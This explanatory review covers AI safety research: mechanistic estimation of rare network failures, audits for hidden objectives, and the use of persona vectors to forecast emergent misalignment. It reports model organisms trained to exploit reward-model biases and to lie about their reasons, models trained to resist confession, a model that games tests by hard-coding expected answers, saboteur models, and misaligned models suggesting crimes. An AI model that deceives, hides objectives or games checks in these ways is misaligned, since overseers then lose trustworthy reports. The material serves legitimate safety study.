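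The principle also requires the estimator to be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, the estimator has to derive its answer from the network's structure, without assuming that unexamined inputs resemble examined ones. Suppose a rough analysis suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the output is 1 on each of 100 inputs, out of 2ⁿ possible ones. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator would return 100/2ⁿ, because it would use the 100 results for those inputs only and keep the estimate of 0 for the rest. If the network really does output 1 every time, ARC expects there to be a reason, which the explanation should include. Sampling would fail on a model that behaves well only when tested, but a mechanistic estimator would not necessarily fail.

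ARC's argument for the principle is that a large discrepancy between a rough analysis and the truth must have a cause. For example, a rough analysis might suggest that a logic circuit outputs 1 half the time when the true rate is 49%, a difference that about 10,000 samples would reveal. The cause might be that several parts of the circuit reuse the same inputs, which the explanation can include. Or it might be that only ten input bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation then only has to identify the ten bits, because the estimator can check every combination. These cases make the principle plausible, but they don't show that every discrepancy has a cause that can be explained briefly.

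The conjecture is bold, implying, for instance, that someone could work out how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play. ARC has confirmed it in some cases that involve no training. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that compete with sampling on several problems, such as estimating the fraction of possible assignments that satisfy a random logical formula.

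A stronger version of the conjecture has now been disproved. ARC had conjectured that a mechanistic estimator could always keep the running total of its squared errors finite. That would be strictly better than sampling, whose squared error after *N* samples is proportional to 1/*N*, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which the team checked with the proof-verification program Lean. The counterexample doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, which only requires mechanistic estimators to do as well as sampling. But it rules out a possible substitute for the missing definition of "mechanistic". If mechanistic estimators could always beat sampling, AI systems might have found them by searching for any estimator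 that did, because beating sampling is a purely formal property. Hilton and colleagues now doubt that a simple substitute exists.

### Passing a distribution through the layers

ARC's main method for neural networks is cumulant propagation. It starts with a description of all possible inputs and calculates how each layer changes that description.

Take a single input *x* from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. A ReLU, one of the most common activation functions, outputs *x* if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The average output is

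∫₀^∞ *x* e^(−*x*²/2)/√(2π) d*x* = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399.

The second moment, the average of the squared output, is 0.5 because *x*² averages 1 and the ReLU keeps only the half that comes from positive inputs. The variance is therefore 0.5 − 0.399² ≈ 0.341. These figures describe the output over all possible inputs, and calculating them did not require running the ReLU on any input.

Suppose a neuron in the next layer receives two such outputs, *a*₁ and *a*₂, which are independent. It computes 2*a*₁ − *a*₂ and applies another ReLU. The sum has mean 2 × 0.399 − 0.399 = 0.399 and variance 4 × 0.341 + 0.341 ≈ 1.70. If it were normally distributed, the neuron's average output would be 0.744. The true average is 0.645. The estimate is too high because the sum's distribution is lopsided, which its mean and variance don't capture.

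Cumulants are numbers that describe a distribution. The first is its mean, the second is its variance, and the third measures how lopsided it is. Higher cumulants describe finer departures from the normal distribution, or bell curve, for which every cumulant after the second is zero. In the example, correcting for the third cumulant lowers the estimate to 0.718, and correcting for the fourth lowers it to 0.688. The estimate improves slowly because the neuron has only two inputs. In a wide network, each neuron adds up hundreds of small contributions, so the sum is much closer to normal and a few cumulants describe it well.

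Neurons also vary together, so the method has to track joint cumulants, the simplest being the covariance of two neurons. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) sets out the full procedure, which starts with a choice of *K*, the highest order of cumulant to track. At each weight matrix, the procedure computes the new cumulants exactly by multiplication. At each activation function, it approximates them with a series. The means in the last layer give the estimate. Greater accuracy takes much more computation, because a layer of 256 neurons has 256 means and about 65,000 covariances, but nearly 17 million third-order cumulants and over 4 billion fourth-order ones, before using symmetry to reduce these counts.

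Cutting off the series creates a problem that Wu and colleagues had to solve. If two standard normal values have correlation *ρ*, their covariance after a ReLU is

0.25*ρ* + 0.080*ρ*² + …

Two neurons in a random network of width 256 typically have a correlation of about 0.06, so the first term alone is only 2% too low. But a neuron's correlation with itself is 1, so the first term gives its variance as 0.25 instead of 0.341. Widening the network reduces only the first error, so the researchers separately calculate cases where the same neuron appears more than once. When they left out this adjustment and a related one, the method's error stopped falling as the networks got wider.

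### Results on wide random networks

Wu and colleagues tested the method on MLPs, which are plain networks without attention heads. Every layer had the same width *n*, and the weights were random, with mean 0 and variance 2/*n*. The task was to use a network's weights to estimate the average value of each output over normally distributed random inputs. To find the right answers, they ran each network on about 17 billion samples.

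At width 256, the best versions of the method achieved the following results against sampling with the same number of arithmetic operations:

| Hidden layers | Performance against sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times better |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times better |
| 8 | Worse once the method tracks fourth-order cumulants |

A standard improvement on random sampling, which spaces the inputs more evenly, gained only a factor of 1 to 10.

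The researchers also proved that their method needs time proportional to *n*/*ε*² for a squared error of about *ε*², compared with *n*²/*ε*² for sampling, so in theory its advantage grows in proportion to the width. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, a small enough *ε*, and polynomial activation functions. ReLU is not a polynomial, but the experiments with it followed the predicted pattern. The comparison counts operations rather than seconds. The method often takes longer to run than sampling because the Alignment Research Center made no serious attempt to optimise the code for hardware, according to *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*.

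The results for rare events are more relevant to safety. ARC's first empirical paper looked at how often a transformer would choose a particular token that it rarely produces. Here, the researchers replaced the last ReLU in their four-layer networks with a test of whether the value exceeded 3, so the average output became the probability of passing the test. They gave their method about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take. With that many samples, random sampling does worse than guessing zero for any event rarer than about 1 in 5,700. The new method had a typical error below 30% for events a hundred times rarer, about 1 in 570,000. Sampling would need around 6 million runs to match that. The method still beat every alternative tested until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer than sampling could handle.

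However, these events were rare by chance. Nobody had trained the networks to avoid them, and no network had learned to hide them. The method also lost its advantage at probabilities of around one in 50 million, so a one-in-a-billion disaster would be about 20 times too rare for it at that budget.

Since the estimate changes smoothly with the weights, developers can also train on it. Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16 by repeatedly lowering the estimated difference between their outputs. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training on samples. They suspect that the estimates got worse as the smaller network's weights became less random. A very rare disaster might never occur in the samples, in which case ordinary training would do nothing to prevent it. Training on an estimate that includes the disaster would penalise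 it from the start.

### A public contest

The weak results on deeper networks led ARC to launch the White-Box Estimation Challenge with AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions. Entrants could use any method to estimate the average outputs of random MLPs within a fixed budget of operations. ARC wrote in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling altogether.

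In Phase 1 of the challenge, in the summer of 2026, the best methods tended to be variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. The networks were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, and the budget was enough to run each one about 65,000 times. A security engineer who blogs as jamesrahenry, and who came 133rd of 311 with an analytic method, describes how several of the best methods worked. Doubling the input to one of these networks doubles its output, so only the direction of the input matters. Several teams used the same set of 66,048 directions, spread almost as evenly as possible.

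Better formulas might not have been enough. One team replaced every approximation in a standard analytic method with the true value, which it could look up because it had built the test networks. Even this idealised version would have placed only about fifth. jamesrahenry also compared sampling with the analytic method at different network sizes. Sampling overtook it at about 24 layers for networks of width 64, but only beyond 48 layers for width 1,024. Phase 1's networks were almost exactly the size at which the two methods performed equally well.

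Phase 1 shows that depth is a serious problem for the estimators people know how to build. It does not refute the matching sampling principle, which says only that a good enough estimator exists. For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks four times wider and half as deep, to give methods like cumulant propagation a better chance. Success on these networks would be less informative about deep ones. One entry, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), gave three-quarters of the weight to an analytic estimate based on covariances and a quarter to sampling. It reported an error about 25% below its baseline. Submissions closed on 17 October 2026, and the organisers do not appear to have published a final ranking yet.

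### Proofs about a small trained model

Unlike an estimate, which can be wrong without warning, a proof gives a guarantee. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers that had learned to pick the largest of several numbers. These transformers had been trained, whereas the networks in ARC's experiments had not.

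The simplest proof runs the model on every possible input and counts the right answers. This gives the exact accuracy but takes a lot of computation. A model that takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63, for example, has about 17 million possible inputs. In their conference slides, Gross and colleagues define the length of a proof as the amount of computation it takes. Understanding the model can shorten the proof. If someone can show that an attention head always favours the largest number, one argument covers a great many inputs.

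The researchers created 102 proof strategies with computer assistance and tested them on models from 151 random seeds. Shorter proofs seemed to require and provide more understanding of how a model worked. When that understanding was more faithful to the model, the proved bound was closer to the model's real accuracy. This suggests a way to measure understanding without judging whether an explanation sounds convincing, because a vague or mistaken explanation will produce a long proof or a weak bound.

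Noise is the main obstacle to extending these proofs to larger models. Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 small effects, each of which could change the output by up to 0.01. A proof has to allow for all of them changing the output in the same direction, for a total of 1. If they are unrelated, their combined effect will usually be around 0.1 or less. Over many layers, these worst-case allowances can make the guarantee useless. In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, the Alignment Research Center proposes giving up the guarantee and using heuristic explanations instead. These can treat small effects as unrelated unless there is a reason to think otherwise, as cumulant propagation does when it drops the higher cumulants. The answer may be wrong if the effects turn out to be related.

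### From random to trained networks

Weights are more likely to be related in a trained network than in a random one, because training adjusts them for their combined effect. A high-order cumulant that would be negligible in a random network may therefore be the one that matters in a trained network, and a method that tracks only the lowest orders would miss it.

ARC compares its answer to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, because every network starts out random. The inductive step would be an algorithm that updates the explanation after each change to the weights during training, so that the estimator always tracks the right cumulants. One idea is for the explanation to describe a more structured random distribution, of which the trained weights would be a typical sample. ARC hopes that building the explanation would take no longer than training, so that the two together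 would take about twice as long as training alone.

Studying only the finished weights might not be enough. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that an efficient reader of the code learns nothing beyond what the program outputs. If someone scrambled a network this way, the weights alone would not help. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) gives this as the reason for watching the training process. He also admits that ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type, and says that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

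ARC has made progress on wide two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained. But Hilton (2026) reports in *AlgZoo* that the largest trained model ARC more or less fully understands has only 32 parameters. ARC could not fully explain the next largest model it studied seriously, which has 432. By comparison, the question models whose attention heads Li and colleagues used for their forecasts had about 19 million parameters.

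Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, points out in *Returning to ARC* that he can easily measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a set of random maths problems, but cannot calculate that rate from how the model works. He thinks it very likely that explanations that would allow such a calculation exist. He sees a less than 50% chance that finding them is not much harder than training the model, and about a 10% chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its work obsolete.

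The inputs to a trained model also follow no known formula. Nobody can deduce from a network's weights how many users will ask for help with homework. Winer would estimate the distribution of inputs from real examples and reserve mechanistic analysis for the model. He reasons that training may have shaped the model to fool people, while nothing has shaped the world's data that way. This reasoning seems less safe for inputs from users deliberately trying to make the model misbehave. ARC has spent very little time on the problem.

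### Estimates that nobody understands

Even if ARC succeeds, people may see only the estimate and understand the models no better. Gross and colleagues began with an account of the model that a person could follow, but ARC expects the explanation of a large network to be written in a formal language, perhaps as long as the network itself and just as hard to read.

ARC accepts this. It doubts that people could ever fully understand a large network, and its plan doesn't require them to. An algorithm uses the explanation to estimate the probability of disaster, and training then lowers that probability. A developer could correct a model without knowing what was wrong with it, because the estimate shows how a small change to each weight would affect the risk.

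But the developer would have to trust the estimate. Anyone can check an estimate for a common event by sampling, but checking one for a one-in-a-billion event would take too many samples, which is why the estimate was needed. Trust would have to come from the method's record on more common events and from theorems. The existing theorems cover average error over random weights, but training against an estimate searches for weights that make it low. Those weights may make the model safer, or they may only make the estimate wrong. Winer recognises that the estimator must stay accurate under such training, and ARC does not yet have one that does.

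The number also depends on the detector that decides which outputs are catastrophic. A capable model might produce a harmful output that the detector passes as safe, and a perfect estimate of how often the detector flags an output would not reveal it. ARC hopes eventually to recognise when a model's output looks good for an unusual reason. Winer says nobody has yet turned this hope into a precise mathematical conjecture.

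## Finding a hidden objective planted in a language model

Auditors often want a short description of a model's objective, because a person could use it to predict what the model will do in situations nobody has tried. An estimate of how often the model will cause harm may not reveal that objective. To test whether auditors can find the objective, researchers need a model whose objective they already know. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues built one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025) and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it.

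### A model that tries to please its grader

AI companies often train chatbots with a reward model, a second network that scores answers as a stand-in for human judgement. A chatbot can learn to exploit flaws in the reward model instead of giving better answers. Marks and colleagues deliberately exaggerated this problem in a version of Claude Haiku. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the three stages of training and a replication of them, with some changes, on the open model Llama 3.3 70B.

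First, the researchers trained the model on synthetic documents describing 52 biases that reward models supposedly have. These included preferring recipes with chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish, and giving lower scores to health advice that tells people to see a doctor. Next, they trained the model to act on 47 of these biases, holding back the other five. Finally, they trained it to conceal what it was doing. This matches one of the 52 biases, which is that reward models supposedly give very low scores to answers that admit to such flaws.

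In one test conversation, an answer about photosynthesis gave an efficiency both as 3.5% and as odds of 1:28, then recommended some documentaries. When the user asked why, the Llama model from before the third stage attributed the answer to biases in reward models. The finished model replied that it found odds a helpful way to express probabilities.

The Llama model also exploited the five biases that the second stage had left out. The documents had described them, but training had never rewarded the model for acting on them. Knowing the objective is therefore more useful than having a list of quirks. Someone who had noticed only the chocolate and the odds could predict more of the same, but someone who had the list of biases and knew that the model does whatever it has learned reward models favour could also predict these five behaviours.

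However, training a model on some of the biases does not automatically give it the objective. Sheshadri and colleagues' main method for the second stage was to train the model on pairs of better and worse answers. When they instead trained it to imitate only the better answers, it exploited the trained biases more than before but the held-out ones less. They suspect that their filter missed some answers that could have exploited a held-out bias but did not, and that the model learned from these to ignore the held-out biases.

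Another test used biases that appeared nowhere in training. The model read a news article that attributed a new preference, such as a liking for bullet points, either to reward models or to someone else, such as a mathematician. A model with the objective of pleasing reward models should follow the preference more often when the article attributes it to them. Training widened this difference by 11 percentage points in the original Claude model, but the increase in the Llama copy was small and could have been chance. The copy may have learned something narrower, such as acting on the biases in its training documents. Both descriptions correctly predict the five held-out behaviours, but their predictions differ for biases introduced after training.

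### The game and its replay

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a later study of many planted behaviours, reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that features from sparse autoencoders helped teams identify it. But four teams are too few to compare tools reliably, and a team that has learned the answer cannot repeat the exercise.

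Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* describes an AI agent that started afresh on each attempt at the same game and solved it 13% of the time. It tended to stick with its first hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. The developers had used this game while improving the agent, so success rates on an unfamiliar model may be lower.

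Anthropic found that interpretability tools and a search of the training data were both key to winning. In one run, the agent used the interpretability tools to find signs that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by questioning the model. Searching the training data can be more direct, because the synthetic documents describe the biases in plain words. It would probably help less with a model that had learned to please its reward model during ordinary training, because the training documents might not describe the habit.

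The sparse autoencoder in the original game also had an advantage, because Marks and colleagues had trained it on the synthetic documents. In the replication, Sheshadri and colleagues used an off-the-shelf autoencoder for Llama. They found a feature that was active on the documents about reward models, and also when the model put a country's population in brackets, recommended a film or urged people to vote. The feature linked habits that look unrelated, which could help an auditor see what they have in common.

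But the researchers already knew the hidden objective, and they found the feature using prompts from the model's own training data. In the original Llama, the feature responded mainly to technical text such as chemistry terms, so an auditor relying on a label based on those examples might have ignored it. Sheshadri and colleagues say they don't know whether the feature would have helped a team in a real game.

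### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

AuditBench gives a broader comparison, using 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. For each behaviour, two models learned it from documents describing it and two from example conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained all of them not to confess, using one of two methods. The weaker method trained the model to imitate evasive answers, and the stronger one also penalised confessions. According to the project's online summary, also called *AuditBench*, the stronger method cut confessions from about 51% of test prompts to 2% in models trained on documents, and from 9% to 1% in those trained on conversations.

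The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also had an extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the researchers counted the run as a success if any guess described the planted behaviour. They ran the agent 16 times on each model with each configuration, for a total of 11,648 runs.

Several of the tools get a model to produce text it would not produce in an ordinary chat. Prefilling forces the model to begin its answer with chosen words. User sampling makes it write the user's next message. Text completion has it continue a passage without the chat format. In the "scaffolded" versions of these tools, another language model writes many varied prompts and collects the results for the agent.

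| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, scaffolded | 58.0% |
| User sampling, scaffolded | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, scaffolded | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, unscaffolded | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools all work without reading the model's internals. The five tools that read them are sparse autoencoders, two kinds of steering, activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations) and the logit lens, which translates activations from the middle of a model directly into words. These five raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations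 and had the same weaker training, and they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with the stronger training.

That last result is surprising because the researchers had trained the models to resist questioning, not to hide anything from tools that read activations. A commenter on the *AuditBench* summary called this a meaningful reason to doubt that interpretability will help with auditing. Another replied that it is mostly evidence against today's methods, since researchers have explored only a small part of what might be possible. That seems right, though years of work on the current methods should also lower expectations of similar ones.

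Interpretability tools sometimes helped a great deal. One model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever specific legislation came up. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, and in 8 of 16 when features about AI governance led it to ask about policy. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two scaffolded tools. For the model that favoured Anthropic researchers, no interpretability tool helped. Scaffolded user sampling, however, revealed the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model had learned it, because the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic.

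### Having the evidence and using it

A tool can produce the right evidence without helping the agent find the answer, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. While developing the tools, they had a language model judge whether a tool's output contained information about the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well on this test did not always improve the agent's success rate.

The agent never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs where it was available. It also used prefilling poorly, making the model start with words the model would probably have chosen anyway. Scaffolding helps because the agent no longer has to think of good prompts.

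Other tools distracted the agent. Models steered towards honesty often described faults they did not have, and the agent investigated these. In runs where it read summaries from Petri, it questioned the model about a third as often as with chat alone, and in half of those runs it used its questions to test ideas from the summaries.

The agent also sometimes found the right evidence but failed to recognise what it meant. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the answers expected by the tests. Its active features included one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and code, and never checked for this kind of cheating. In another case, Petri's summaries described a model becoming increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation. This was the planted behaviour, but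 the agent mistook it for flattery.

A better agent might close some of this gap, so the low scores partly reflect the limits of Claude Haiku 4.5. The scoring was also lenient, because every model had a planted behaviour and the agent could make nine wrong guesses out of ten without penalty. An auditor deciding whether to release a model would need to know how often the method raises false alarms.

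### Traces of narrow training

The main objection to these tests is that planting a behaviour may make it unnaturally easy to find. Researchers usually do it by further training, or finetuning, a finished model on a large amount of text about one subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that this changes the model even when it processes text about something else. They ran 10,000 unrelated passages through a model before and after finetuning and calculated the average change in its activations,

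*δ*ⱼ = average of (*h*ⱼ after − *h*ⱼ before),

at each of the first five positions *j*. They then translated *δ*ⱼ into words and also added multiples of it to the finetuned model's activations. A model trained on false facts about baking produced words such as "culinary", and when steered with *δ*ⱼ it brought up cake in reply to an unrelated request.

An agent received this information and investigated 33 finetuned models. It identified the general subject of the training for 91% of them when it could ask each model up to five questions, and for 82% when it could not ask any. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few traces or none.

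Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cake, the model can make better predictions by always representing cake. They tested this by restoring the original model's activation along the direction of *δ*, leaving everything else in the finetuned model alone:

*h*′ = *P h*before + (*I* − *P*) *h*after, where *P* = *δδ*ᵀ/‖*δ*‖².

The change made all three tested models worse at predicting the finetuning documents. It made two of them better at predicting ordinary web text, as the explanation implies. The third had changed so much in training that its result for web text was hard to interpret.

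An auditor can therefore look for a concept that is active for no apparent reason. A habit acquired in ordinary training may not leave such an obvious clue. This could be why *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) found that similar tools did not help predict behaviour in real conversations.

Some planted behaviours are visible without any interpretability tool. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* examined smaller, Qwen-based AuditBench models trained on documents about a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. About 15% of their outputs mentioned the assistant or its fictional maker. In a sample of these leaks, 41% were unrelated to the prompt, and about half of those also described the hidden behaviour, so roughly 3% of all outputs revealed it unprompted. One of AuditBench's creators replied that the main results come from the Llama models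 and that the Qwen models were trained without reasoning. This may explain why some of the Qwen models reasoned badly, which Arcadia Alignment also criticised, but it doesn't explain the leaks.

### The same quirk made in different ways

If narrow training causes the traces, mixing in unrelated text should weaken them. Minder and colleagues found that adding one unrelated document for every ten about the planted subject weakened the traces greatly. With equal amounts of each, their agents could no longer reliably identify the subject. In one small model, however, mixing also weakened the false beliefs that the training had planted.

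Szablewski and colleagues tested this more broadly. They trained 61 small models, each with one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. If a tool found the quirk more easily in one of these models than in another, a difference in how often they showed it could not be the main reason.

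Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data had inconsistent effects. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it made the quirk harder to find in two, easier in two, and made little difference in four. The training method often made a large difference, but the method that made one quirk easiest to find often did not do the same for another. Changing the order of the training data had little effect, so chance differences between training runs probably don't explain the variation, though the researchers checked this only for the baking quirk.

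The most realistic of the seven methods worked the quirk into the broad data from one stage of the model's original training. Activation oracles identified only 10.8% of these quirks, compared with about 41% across all the trained models. Quirks were also hard to find when a model had learned them by imitating the outputs of another model that had them, with an average of 16.3% identified. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the artificial style of the usual training documents leaves a trace, and that models trained by imitation lack this trace because they learn only from another model's ordinary answers.

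These models had only about a billion parameters, and their quirks were trivial. But the results are a good reason to doubt that a success rate measured on one type of planted model will apply to another, let alone to a fault that arose naturally.

Artificial training can also make a behaviour harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, studied models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule when answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether to buy a car. The training had damaged the models so badly that one gave no reason when asked to explain its decision. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 such models with a gentler method. The more a model's general abilities recovered, the more the logit lens tended to improve at revealing its rule. Tests on planted behaviours may therefore underestimate some tools as well as overestimate others.

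### The case for planted behaviours

People who build these tests accept much of the criticism. Anthropic acknowledges that planted behaviours may not be representative, but values them because researchers know the right answer and can measure what an audit misses. If an audit finds nothing in a model with no planted behaviour, the model could be safe or the method could be poor.

AuditBench includes four versions of each behaviour because nobody knows which kind of training best imitates the difficulty of auditing future models. It recommends testing tools on many kinds. The average success rate across tools ranged from 51.3% on the easiest kind to 22.2% on the hardest. Szablewski and colleagues suggest adding models that learned by imitation and matching how strongly the models show each behaviour.

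Narrowly trained models might also resemble dangerous ones in some ways. *Narrow Finetuning Is Different* (Cloud and Slocum, 2025) points out that a model inclined to scheme might represent scheming even in unrelated situations, much as the baking models always represent cake. If so, the traces would be a realistic clue. But this is a guess about models that nobody has yet been able to study.

A more practical defence is to test a company's whole pre-release audit on harmless models as well as harmful ones. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) did this in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, using three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and two harmless ones. A person working with an automated agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the harmless models. Five models are too few to estimate an error rate, and the researchers had not trained the saboteurs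 to hide what they were doing.

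## Forecasting how training data will change a model's character

An audit finds a fault only after training has created it. Developers would save effort and avoid some risk if they could predict from the training data how it would change a model. Reading the data isn't always enough, because models can learn bad behavior from examples that look harmless. *Persona Vectors*, a 2025 Anthropic study by Chen, Arditi and colleagues, proposed predicting these changes from the activations that the data produce in the model before training.

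### Turning a trait into a direction

The method starts with a trait that someone can describe in words, such as sycophancy (flattering users, or agreeing with them when they are wrong) or a tendency to invent facts. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) describes the steps. A language model writes forty questions, a scoring guide and five pairs of instructions. In each pair, one instruction calls for the trait and the other for its absence. Twenty of the questions are for finding the direction and the other twenty are for testing it. The target model answers each of the first twenty ten times under every instruction, which gives 1,000 answers of each kind. Another model scores the answers and discards any that don't match their instruction.

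The researchers then average the model's activations at one layer over the words of each answer, and over all the answers of each kind. The persona vector is the difference between the two averages:

*v* = mean *h* with the trait − mean *h* without it.

To score any other activation *h* for the trait, they project it onto this direction, a calculation that *Neural Transparency* (2025) writes as

*s* = (*h* · *v*)/‖*v*‖.

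According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the score at the last token of a prompt predicts how strongly the trait will appear in the answer, before the model has written any of it.

To forecast the effect of training, the researchers compare each response in the training data with the response the model would have given to the same prompt:

Δ = average of (*h*data − *h*own) · *v*/‖*v*‖.

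Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the average was (4, 3) for sycophantic answers and (1, −1) for the others. The persona vector is then (3, 4), which has length 5. The table shows three invented training examples.

| Prompt | Training response | Score | Model's own response | Score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review my business plan | (5, 5) | 7 | (2, 1) | 2 | 5 |
| Write a gushing wedding toast | (6, 3) | 6 | (2, 6) | 6 | 0 |
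| Explain photosynthesis | (5, 0) | 3 | (1, 3) | 3 | 0 |

The average difference is about 1.7, and all of it comes from the business plan. The toast scores nearly as high, but the model would have been just as flattering without training, so this example shouldn't make it more sycophantic. In the photosynthesis example, the two activations are as far apart as those for the business plan, but the difference is at right angles to the persona vector. Training on this example might therefore change the model's style or language without making it more sycophantic.

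Chen, Arditi and colleagues reported a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning moved a model along a persona vector and how strongly the model then showed the trait. Because that movement can only be measured after training, they also used the data itself to flag suspicious datasets in advance. According to the textbook, this method can also flag individual examples that filters based on language models miss. Such a tool might be needed because data with no harmful content can still change a model's character. The researchers found, for example, that training on maths problems with invalid solutions made a model more inclined to be "evil".

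### Narrow data with broad effects

Training a model to behave badly in one area can make it behave badly in others, an effect called emergent misalignment. Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect after training on bad advice about health, law, money and other subjects. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for ways to make money quickly. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

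*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reserves the term "emergent misalignment" for misbehaviour that appears outside the subject of the training data and isn't just a loss of ability. Even the best-known training methods for producing it don't always work. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. It appeared late in training, when the models had nearly finished learning the task, so stopping earlier could often prevent it. A forecast based only on the data will therefore be wrong for some models and some lengths of training.

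A model trained to give bad advice about cars can become malicious in general, even though it could learn only to give bad advice about cars. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) reports that the narrow solution exists, but that the general one fits the training data better and is more robust to small disturbances. The OpenAI researchers suggest that a model learns to represent many kinds of character, including villains, from its original training text. If so, making a villain more prominent is an easy way to make bad advice more likely, and it also affects everything else the model writes.

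They looked for such characters with a sparse autoencoder that had 2.1 million features. They compared average activations on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning, and took 1,000 features whose activity had increased. They then steered GPT-4o with each one and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, called the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally dubious characters and to prompts that try to get round a model's safeguards by giving it a role to play. Adding this feature's direction made the original model misbehave, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. The change in this feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others in the study.

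The toxic persona feature may also give early warning of misbehaviour. When researchers mixed good and bad data in different proportions, misbehaviour appeared when 25% of the health advice was bad, or 75% of the code. The feature was substantially more active when only 5% of the data was bad, though the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test, so this could be a false alarm. A separate result makes the warning more credible, because the feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on programming problems, which scored 0% on the main test but was more deceptive in others.

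The percentage of bad data alone is a poor predictor of misalignment. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), training on one selection of 5% of the bad examples produced misalignment rates of up to 60%, while training on a different 5% produced only 20%.

OpenAI's warning comes from a model that has already trained briefly on the data. A forecast made before that training can work only if the relevant directions already exist in the model, and there is good evidence that they do. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that persona vectors taken from early in a model's original training could still steer the finished chatbot. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models, where steering with a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. In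 *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), blocking a set of persona directions throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero.

### Wrong answers without harmful text

In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) gave persona vectors a harder test with data that were false but harmless. They made twenty datasets, with five levels of wrongness in each of maths, trivia, cooking and sport. A mildly wrong trivia answer places the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, while an extremely wrong one has it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. Models trained on more wrong answers behaved worse. Among those trained on maths, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% to over 60%.

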